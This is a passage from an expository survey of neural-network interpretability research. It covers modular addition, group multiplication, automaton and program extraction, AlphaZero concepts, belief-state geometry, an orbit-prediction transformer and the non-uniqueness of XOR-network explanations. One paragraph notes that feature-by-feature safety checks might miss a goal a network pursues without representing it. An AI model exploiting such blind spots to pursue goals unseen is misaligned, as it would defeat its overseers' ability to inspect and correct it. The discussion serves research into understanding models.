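In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the clock exists in trained networks at all. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the sums entering the neurons. In both networks, the values for a given frequency formed the flat disc of midpoints that the pizza predicts. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

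They offer a mathematical reason. Each neuron receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the values form a disc. If they vary independently, the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's circle, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

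This undermines the claim that attention does the multiplication, but it doesn't explain the evidence about the outputs. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the scores for correct answers depended on the distance between the inputs. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the standard transformer 0.85. In Nanda's network, multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained at least 93% of the variation along the relevant directions, whereas under the pure pizza formula they would explain only about 81% (8/π²). Two networks could start with the same disc and still differ in how well their neurons cancel the effect of distance.

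*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both networks as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. One group of neurons in the fixed-attention network for 59 has a frequency of 15, so its activity repeats about every 59/15, or 3.9, numbers. A neuron in this group that is strongly active for one number is also active for the numbers four above and four below. Each group narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

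At this level of description, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm, but they are different algorithms if the choice between multiplying and averaging counts as a step. In all the accounts, the network represents numbers as waves and combines several frequencies. Researchers have revised their explanation of how the neurons get from the separate inputs to their sum.

The answer may also depend on the type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model trained to produce the picture that represents the sum of two pictured numbers. The model showed grokking and used the same trigonometric identities. The combined terms were already present after attention mixed the inputs but before the next nonlinear function. The clock account puts the multiplication in about the same place, so a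 clock-like step may occur in at least some trained networks.

### Two readings of group multiplication

Another disagreement concerns a harder task, combining two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call this system a group and call combining its members multiplication.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It relies on a representation, ρ, which assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c:

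score(c) = trace(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues found that scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs. The same two accounted for almost all of its input and output tables. Ablating them destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

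Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to sets of rearrangements called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that puts object 1 in position 5.

The simplest case is again XOR. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and combining two of them gives an odd result when exactly one is odd. One neuron is active when the left input is even and the right is odd, and another is active in the reverse case, which is the one-alone algorithm. Other neurons handle positions in a similar way. Their contributions from the two inputs cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement has a particular object in a particular position. Five objects and five positions give 25 such facts,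 which together identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Swapping the tables for the left and right inputs reduced average accuracy to 1%, because the networks use different sets for the two inputs. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100% because the contributions still cancelled.

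Their most revealing experiment improved the networks by changing how the neurons respond to negative sums. An ordinary neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so on its own it can't distinguish contributions that cancel from contributions that add up to a negative number. The coset account predicts that a neuron that outputs the absolute value of the sum would work better. When the researchers made this change, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

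They also proved that counting the cosets shared by the correct answer and c gives scores that correlate with the trace formula, so the match with the outputs fits both accounts. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the even-odd case, where each matrix is a single number.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts are incomplete. They found that the network learns a small set of vectors, which each matrix rearranges. For one representation, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. This connects the matrices to the rearrangements without requiring the network to multiply matrices.

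To check their explanation, they used it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee or saves no time. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. This is good evidence that their explanation captures something the others missed, though for more than half of the networks it could not guarantee 95% accuracy.

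### Extracting automata

All these explanations took a lot of work by people who knew the relevant mathematics. Researchers have also tried to extract rules automatically, mostly from recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each one.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) converts an RNN that accepts or rejects sequences into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton can compute the XOR of all the bits in a sequence with two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. It changes state whenever it reads a 1.

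Weiss and colleagues use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first checks whether a sequence belongs to the set, which is easy to find out by running the RNN. The second checks whether the current automaton is correct and, if it isn't, must return a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. Testing every sequence is impossible, so they compare the automaton with a simplified, finite-state version of the RNN. If the two disagree, either the automaton or the simplified version needs to be refined.

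This approach can extract accurate automata even from RNNs with large hidden states. But a finite automaton can't represent every rule. For example, checking whether brackets balance at any depth requires counting without limit, and a finite automaton can count only as far as its number of states allows.

### From hidden states to code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned RNNs into short Python programs. Their system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest RNN that can learn a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights in ways that don't change the network's behaviour, converts the hidden states into bits or whole numbers, and searches for the simplest formulas that connect them.

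The conversion works because the hidden states often form a regular grid. Suppose a hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can treat them as the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

In an RNN trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program it produced comes down to two rules:

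output = carry XOR c XOR d

next carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the standard method for adding in binary. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program is correct for all binary numbers, not only those they had tested.

The simplification step can decide whether a rule is readable. For one RNN that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program before simplification had five interlinked variables, with constants such as 198 and 483. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up. Both programs are correct, but they use different coordinates for the hidden state.

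MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. This rate applies only to tasks an RNN could learn perfectly, because the researchers had dropped the others beforehand. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the 62 when given examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 that MIPS solved.

| Type of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
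| Running total, keeping the remainder | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| XOR of recent bits | Last 2 or 3 | Last 4 |
| Summaries of a list | Sum of the last 2 to 7 numbers | Minimum, maximum, most frequent number |
| Patterns in bits | XOR of all bits so far | Palindromes, balanced brackets |

Michaud and colleagues identified two main reasons MIPS failed. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table of state changes, and the search could not find a formula that fitted every entry, although a person could look past the errors. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number, the RNN stored information as a continuous quantity, which MIPS can't represent.

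MIPS also can't detect when a network represents numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle, as the modular-addition networks do. It's not clear whether this is why it failed on larger remainders, but the limitation shows that an automatic method can find only the kinds of structure its designers built it to detect.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network as a puzzle to test how far people can get from weights alone. Solvers had to work out what the network did. The firm's engineers had built it by hand, and it output 0 for almost every input. The firm later described how Alex, a university student, solved the puzzle.

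He made good progress at the end of the network. The weights were all whole numbers, so he could tell that nobody had trained it. The last two layers compared a 16-byte number with a fixed one. For each byte v and its target x, they calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This equals 1 when v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The output neuron added the results for all 16 bytes and subtracted 15, so it gave 1 only if every byte matched.

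The rest of the network was much harder. Alex spent hours looking for readable circuits without success. He then rewrote the network as a set of equations and tried to solve for an input that would produce a 1, but the solver never finished. He merged neurons that only passed values along, which cut the problem from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. After he worked out the largest value each neuron could take, a different solver reduced the problem to 20,000 variables and then got stuck.

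The breakthrough came when he stopped analysing the network and thought about the person who had built it. A good puzzle would need a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which scrambles a text into a number of fixed length. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, so he asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions used 32 blocks, and nearly all of them did. He then ran several on the same text and found that the result from one called MD5 matched the network's second-to-last layer.

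A few matching outputs don't prove that the network always computes MD5, and its outputs differed from MD5's for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched the neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the difference to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the input incorrectly. For a 384-bit text, the first two bytes of the length should have been 128 and 1, but the network stored 384 and 0. The designers hadn't known about this bug. "It computes MD5" was a good explanation but not quite the network's complete rule. Alex could find the exception only because he had a precise rule to compare the network with.

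Even then, he couldn't run MD5 backwards, so he followed hints in the puzzle and tried pairs of English words until one produced the right hash. An earlier attempt had failed because his list of 10,000 words was too short.

Alex could explain the last two layers by reading the weights, but he had to recognise a known algorithm to explain the thousands before them. Once he had identified the algorithm, he could check it neuron by neuron. This strategy depends on the network using a known algorithm, which is likely if a person designed the network and much less certain if it was trained.

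### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training data, and researchers disagree about whether they use a single rule for it. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers and promote the answers that fit. For 36 + 59, one neuron might promote answers between 90 and 100 and another might promote answers that end in 5. Together they give 95 the most support, so no neuron has to calculate the sum.

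In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more unified structure in three mid-sized models. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's position on several circles with its overall size along a straight line. The positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the circle. The models appear to combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the clock combines angles. They need the straight line because ordinary sums, unlike remainders, don't go back to zero.

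These findings may be compatible. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so it could be using one of the circles. A neuron that promotes answers between 90 and 100 could be using the straight line. The heuristics would then describe what individual neurons do, and the helix would describe what they do together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers traced one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size, which would fit either description.

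Neither account is as complete as the one for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their network's neurons with formulas and get the same answers. In Haiku, one intervention on addition gave an answer that the proposed account did not predict. The models also make arithmetic mistakes, and a complete rule would have to predict those too.

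## Can rules be found in structure that matches no human concept?

People already knew nearly every rule that researchers have recovered from a network. The modular-addition networks used textbook trigonometry, and Alex could explain the Jane Street network only because MD5 already existed. A trained network may also contain structure that nobody has described, which could mean three different things.

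A network may have learned a familiar concept but encoded it in an unfamiliar way. For example, linear probes couldn't read the board in Othello-GPT until researchers trained them to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of what colour it was. Researchers have evidence of an unfamiliar encoding when they find a translation that lets a short rule in familiar terms predict the activations and the effects of changing them.

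Alternatively, the network may have learned a concept that people don't yet have but could learn. No simple combination of known concepts would then predict the activations, but someone who studied a few examples of the concept could recognise further examples.

The structure may also have no short description. A function that takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1 can be written as a table of 1,024 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. Some of these functions have much shorter descriptions, such as the XOR of all ten inputs, but there are too few short descriptions to cover every table. In any language, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. Trained networks differ from random functions because they have learned regularities in their data, but those regularities need not be simple. This case is the hardest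 to establish, because researchers who fail to find a short rule may have been looking in the wrong terms.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts because people have spent centuries writing down their own concepts of the game. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and predicts the result, with a tree search that explores how the game might continue.

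In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network represents concepts that human players use. They took some concepts from the hand-written scoring formula of Stockfish 8, another chess program, and wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained linear probes for these concepts at every layer and at many stages of training, using positions from human games. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights.

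Probes predicted many of the concepts poorly until about 32,000 steps into training. From then on, their accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers, then levelled off. AlphaZero therefore learned something close to many human concepts without seeing a human game, although the probes don't show that it uses them to choose moves.

A poor fit to a human concept can be a sign that the network represents a related but different concept. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations as AlphaZero improved, and then harder again. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some very large errors. In 12 of the most extreme cases, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The network's activations seem to reflect the coming capture, which Stockfish's formula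 had not yet counted.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers, where accuracy had levelled off, either choose moves or compute features outside their list.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for concepts outside any such list. They started from AlphaZero's plans. In a given position, its tree search prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others, and they assumed that one or more concepts lie behind the preference. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

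v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ is the list along a worse one. If the preferred moves make a player's pieces more mobile, for example, v might be a direction for mobility. To find concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions with few non-zero entries, because a concept should leave out irrelevant information.

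This procedure produces many candidates, which may or may not be meaningful. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first tested whether each candidate was teachable by showing another AI player positions that exemplified it and measuring whether that player improved faster at such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty by comparing the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with its activations on human games, and kept only candidates containing information specific to AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

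A candidate may fail the teaching test because it is a meaningless direction that happens to satisfy the inequalities, or because it stands for a real concept that the AI student couldn't learn. The test doesn't distinguish between the two, so the 97.6% failure rate doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. The novelty test has a similar weakness, because people may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

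The last test was on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, who each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four found its moves more often than before, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain amounts to three puzzles at most. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts, so the grandmasters may partly have learned its general style. Schut and colleagues describe the human study as preliminary and small.

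*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the PNAS version of the study, gives an example of what the grandmasters had to learn. White's queen and rook are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

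Every part of that plan is familiar to a chess player. The judgement about when to use it seems to be new, and Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's concepts often differ from human ones in this way. The result therefore supports the possibility that people can learn new concepts from a network, but only for concepts close to what experts already know.

The grandmasters learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues note that machine concepts in other fields may require new language. A new word is useful only if people who have learned it agree on how it applies to new cases and it helps them predict what the network will do.

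### Predicting the structure before looking

Both chess studies began with the trained network. Another approach is to work out mathematically what a good predictor must track, then check whether the network tracks it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) for transformers trained on sequences from a hidden process.

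They illustrate the theory with a process that repeats a simple pattern, 0, then 1, then a random bit. It has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after what the process is about to produce. A predictor sees the bits but not the states, so it has to infer where in the pattern it is. Its belief is a list η of three probabilities, one for each state. After it sees a bit x, the new belief is

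η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Each entry of the table T(x) is the probability that the process, starting in one state, produces x and moves to another. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and then sees a 0. The process can't have been in One. It always produces a 0 from Zero and does so half the time from Random, so the previous state is twice as likely to have been Zero as Random. The process then moves from Zero to One or from Random to Zero, so the new belief is 1/3 for Zero, 2/3 for One and nothing for Random. Repeating this update gives only seven possible beliefs.

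| Bits seen so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next bit is 0 | Chance that the bit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of these beliefs, those in the rows for no bits, "1, 0" and "0, 1", give the same prediction for the next bit. A network that kept only its next prediction could treat them as one. But they differ about the bit after that, so a good predictor has to keep them apart. The theory predicts more than this separation. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, so the seven beliefs form a particular arrangement of seven points. Shai and colleagues expected to find such an arrangement in a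 transformer's activations, up to a linear translation

belief ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations, W is a table of weights and c is a list of constants.

They tested this on less tidy processes. One, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Starting from equal probabilities, the predictor gives the first state a probability of 85% after one A. If a B follows, the probabilities become about 36%, 59% and 5%. If the B comes before the A, the first two are swapped. Longer sequences produce a growing number of distinct sets of probabilities, which together form a fractal, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself.

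The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of only 64 numbers. When the researchers fitted the linear translation to its final layer, the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the translation to 20% of the data and applied it to the rest. A translation from 64 numbers to a triangle might produce the expected shape from almost anything, so they also fitted one after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs. That translation sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

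Another process gives two random bits followed by their XOR, over and over. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers couldn't find these beliefs in any single layer, but found them by combining the activations from all the layers. Distances between the activations matched distances between beliefs well (an R² of 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that don't affect its prediction of the next bit but do affect later predictions.

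Three small tables and one formula generate the whole fractal, though someone who saw it without knowing the theory might reasonably have decided that it had no short description. A complicated appearance is therefore poor evidence that no simple rule exists.

Shai and colleagues showed where the beliefs are, but they did not intervene on the activations or look for the mechanism that calculates and updates them. Good prediction also does not require a linear encoding, since a hand-built transformer solves the XOR process perfectly without one. A more serious limit is that researchers have to know the hidden process to work out the beliefs. The processes in this study had at most five states and three tokens. For ordinary text, nobody knows the process, and the beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could at best store them in compressed form.

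### Curved representations

A belief can lie anywhere in a triangle, so it doesn't quite fit the view that a feature is a direction present to some degree. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published in May 2026, argues that many concepts form curves or surfaces in activation space. In language models, for example, the months of the year form a loop.

Suppose a network places the months evenly around a circle. January and July are on opposite sides, so the point halfway between them is the centre, where there is no month. A path from January to July that stays close to the months has to follow the circle.

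Goodfire studied a small model of a car in a valley, which predicts the next image from an image and an action. The model's activations for the car's position form a curve. When the researchers moved the activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly along the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another position where the line crossed the curve. The smooth movement is good evidence that the model represents position along the curve. A failed intervention along a straight line therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

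Sparse autoencoders have trouble with such shapes because their dictionaries consist of directions. Three directions spaced evenly around the circle are enough to rebuild every month, but the penalty on the sum of the values is lower with 12 directions, one per month. A month midway between two of the three directions needs a value of 1 on each, for a total of 2, but it needs only a single value of 1 if it has its own direction. With a large enough dictionary, the autoencoder will therefore tend to split the circle into 12 separate features. Each would get an accurate label, such as "June", but the labels would not show that June lies between May and July on the circle.

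Goodfire found this kind of splitting in a real language model. One curve ordered words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder had divided it among 23 features. Automated labels described many of these features by spelling, such as words beginning with "Port" or "Mor", and others as legal party names, triangles or human evolution. Rhyme is a familiar concept, but someone reading the 23 labels probably wouldn't think of it. The information isn't necessarily lost, and Goodfire believes researchers can rebuild such curves by studying the features together.

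Goodfire has also applied its methods to scientific models, which may have learned things that scientists don't know. It reports that a genomic model represents the tree of life as a complicated curved surface, and that a curve in another biological model revealed a previously unknown class of markers for Alzheimer's disease. In April 2026, it followed these with work on explaining predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants. The Alzheimer's result may be the best example of a new concept that people can learn, because scientists can check a marker on patients without using the network. Biologists already had the concept of the tree of life, so they could recognise it in the model.

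### The orbit model that did not learn gravity

Physics offers a more demanding test, because the right rule is short and known exactly. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

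The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. To find out what it had learned, they used a method called an inductive bias probe. They trained the network further on a small amount of data for a new task and looked at how it generalised, instead of reading its activations as an ordinary probe does. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn tasks based on masses, velocities and relative positions.

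The idea is simplest for a game. Two sequences of moves in Othello can lead to the same board. Suppose the researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every possible board, train the network on a few examples and test it on others. If it thinks in terms of boards, it should satisfy two conditions:

- it gives the same label to different sequences that lead to the same board
- it often gives different labels to sequences that lead to different boards

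The first score is the probability that the labels match when the boards are the same. The second is the probability that the labels differ when the boards differ. Both are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 would get a perfect first score.

For planets, Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the Newtonian state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's law.

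| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't even include the distance. The formulas aren't evidence that the network discovered strange laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. The formula also changes from sample to sample, which suggests that no single law underlies the predictions. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on a patchwork of task-specific heuristics.

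The comparison with that second model is not quite fair. The transformer received only positions, and a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The transformer may have had little chance of inferring a planet's mass, which it needs to predict the force. This makes force a harder test than it first appears, but it can't explain why distance is missing from three of the formulas.

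The result also doesn't rule out that the network learned a different rule. The simulation omitted the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a network could predict its path from Kepler's geometry without any notion of force. Kepler's geometry is a human concept too, but not the one the researchers tested. We don't know why training on 20 billion tokens failed to produce anything like gravity, which is the central question of *From Kepler to Newton* (2026).

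In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a different network, a graph neural network trained on orbits. They built Newton's laws of motion, which describe how forces change motion, into its design, so it had to learn only the masses and the force law from the orbits. The result is encouraging for scientists who already know part of the physics, but less so for anyone hoping that an ordinary network will learn all of it on its own.

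Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what networks learn instead when they trained models that already predicted Othello moves to output the whole board. When a model got the board wrong, its version often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. In the labelling test too, models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. These results need not conflict with the work on beliefs, which implies that a good predictor has to distinguish two such boards because they may allow different moves later. A network can store a distinction for one purpose and fail to use it when it learns a new task, and ordinary probes show that Othello-GPT does store the board.

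### Computations without nameable parts

Many researchers who try to understand networks assume that the computation divides into features, each with a meaning that someone could eventually name. There is now plenty of evidence that networks represent many simple concepts as directions, but this doesn't show that everything they compute works this way.

A computer program that repeats a step ten times may use a counter to keep track. The program needs the counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. A researcher who collected the inputs on which it was highest would find nothing in common among them, because it makes sense only to someone who understands the loop. A network could contain similar variables, and the usual method of labelling a feature from its top examples would then fail even if the feature had a single, precise role. Such a feature would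 still have a short description, such as "it counts the steps", but the description would be about the computation rather than the world. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because it may only split features into narrower ones without showing what a feature like the counter does.

A system can also follow a rule that it doesn't store anywhere. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because its search covered thousands of continuations and found better results after the preferred move. Researchers can describe the search exactly, but they may find no feature in the network that represents the reason for the preference. Schut and colleagues therefore used the search as well as the network, though they still assumed that a concept behind a plan would be a direction in the activations.

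Someone who tries to make a network safe by checking each of its features for danger might miss a goal the network pursues, even with a complete list of features. The list can show that a worrying concept is present, but a network might pursue a goal through many small habits without representing the goal, much as bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without any idea of reproduction.

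## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

Researchers may find a short rule that fits a network without knowing whether a different rule would fit just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the available data. Suppose we know that y = pqx but can observe only x and y. We may find that pq is 6, but p and q could still be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the researchers' criteria, given their evidence.

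Having several explanations isn't always a problem, because they may not contradict one another. Physicists can describe a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k in two ways. Lagrangian mechanics uses its position x and velocity v, and derives the motion from

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

Hamiltonian mechanics uses its position and momentum p, and derives the motion from

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Both theories lead to the same law, mass × acceleration = −kx, and p = mv converts any statement about momentum into one about velocity and back. They therefore make the same predictions, and no measurement of the weight could favour one over the other. Philosophers still argue about whether the two theories attribute the same structure to the world.

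Explanations of a network can also differ in this mild way. In the not-both network for XOR, we could read the AND neuron's active state as "false" instead of "true". The neuron then computes NOT (a AND b), and the rest of the algorithm changes to match. But we can't convert the not-both algorithm into the one-alone algorithm, because OR and AND have the same values whichever input is on alone. If two researchers assigned these algorithms to the same pair of on-off neurons, at least one would be wrong, and they could find out who by running the network on all four inputs.

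Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it fits rival theories equally well. In most sciences this happens because researchers can't observe some facts. An interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation, so the uncertainty is usually about which simplified description to accept. Stricter criteria or further experiments may therefore reduce that uncertainty.

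### Counting every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues measured the problem by training small networks on XOR and listing every explanation that met the field's usual criteria. They searched for explanations in two orders because researchers use both.

In the first, they began with circuits. They tried every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself and kept those that made no errors. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates. In the second, they began with candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A mapping between the two was perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, and minimal if it included no neuron it could do without. One network gave these results:

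| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Logical readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | about 45,500 |
| Perfect minimal mappings for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

A small example shows why there can be so many readings. Suppose one hidden neuron has the value a + b and another is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is the first minus twice the second, which equals XOR. Reading the first neuron as on or off requires a cut-off. If the values 1 and 2 count as on, the neuron computes OR. If only 2 counts, it computes AND, but then the two readings together don't determine the output. So only the OR reading works, and it has four versions because we can call either state of each neuron "true".

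If we replace the first neuron with two copies that each have half the weight, the network still computes the same function, but the number of possible readings rises from 4 to 24. Each copy can be read as AND or OR, as long as they aren't both read as AND, which gives three combinations. With three neurons, there are also eight ways to choose which states are "true". The readings don't contradict one another about what happens on ordinary inputs. Each copy holds a count of the inputs that are on, so it records both whether at least one is on and whether both are.

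A figure like 45,500 therefore overstates how much the explanations differ, because it includes many variations of this kind. It is still a problem for anyone who presents one circuit with one interpretation as the only explanation.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew steeply with network size and fell when they trained a network on more tasks at once. The fall makes sense, since an explanation that has to fit several tasks has more ways to fail. Language models learn many tasks, which might leave fewer explanations, but they are also much larger, which might leave more. Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model to find out which effect is stronger. XOR also makes it unusually easy to find multiple explanations. It has only four possible inputs, so an on-off neuron can compute only 16 different functions of them, and many neurons are bound to resemble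 some familiar gate.

### Two algorithms in one network

The mappings are more troubling than the readings, because they show that two different algorithms can pass a causal test in the same network. This doesn't require the unrestricted translations that let any algorithm fit almost any network. It can happen with ordinary on-off neurons, as in this network with two hidden layers:

| a | b | Layer 1: OR | Layer 1: AND | Layer 1: copy of a | Layer 2: a AND NOT b | Layer 2: b AND NOT a | Output |
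|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

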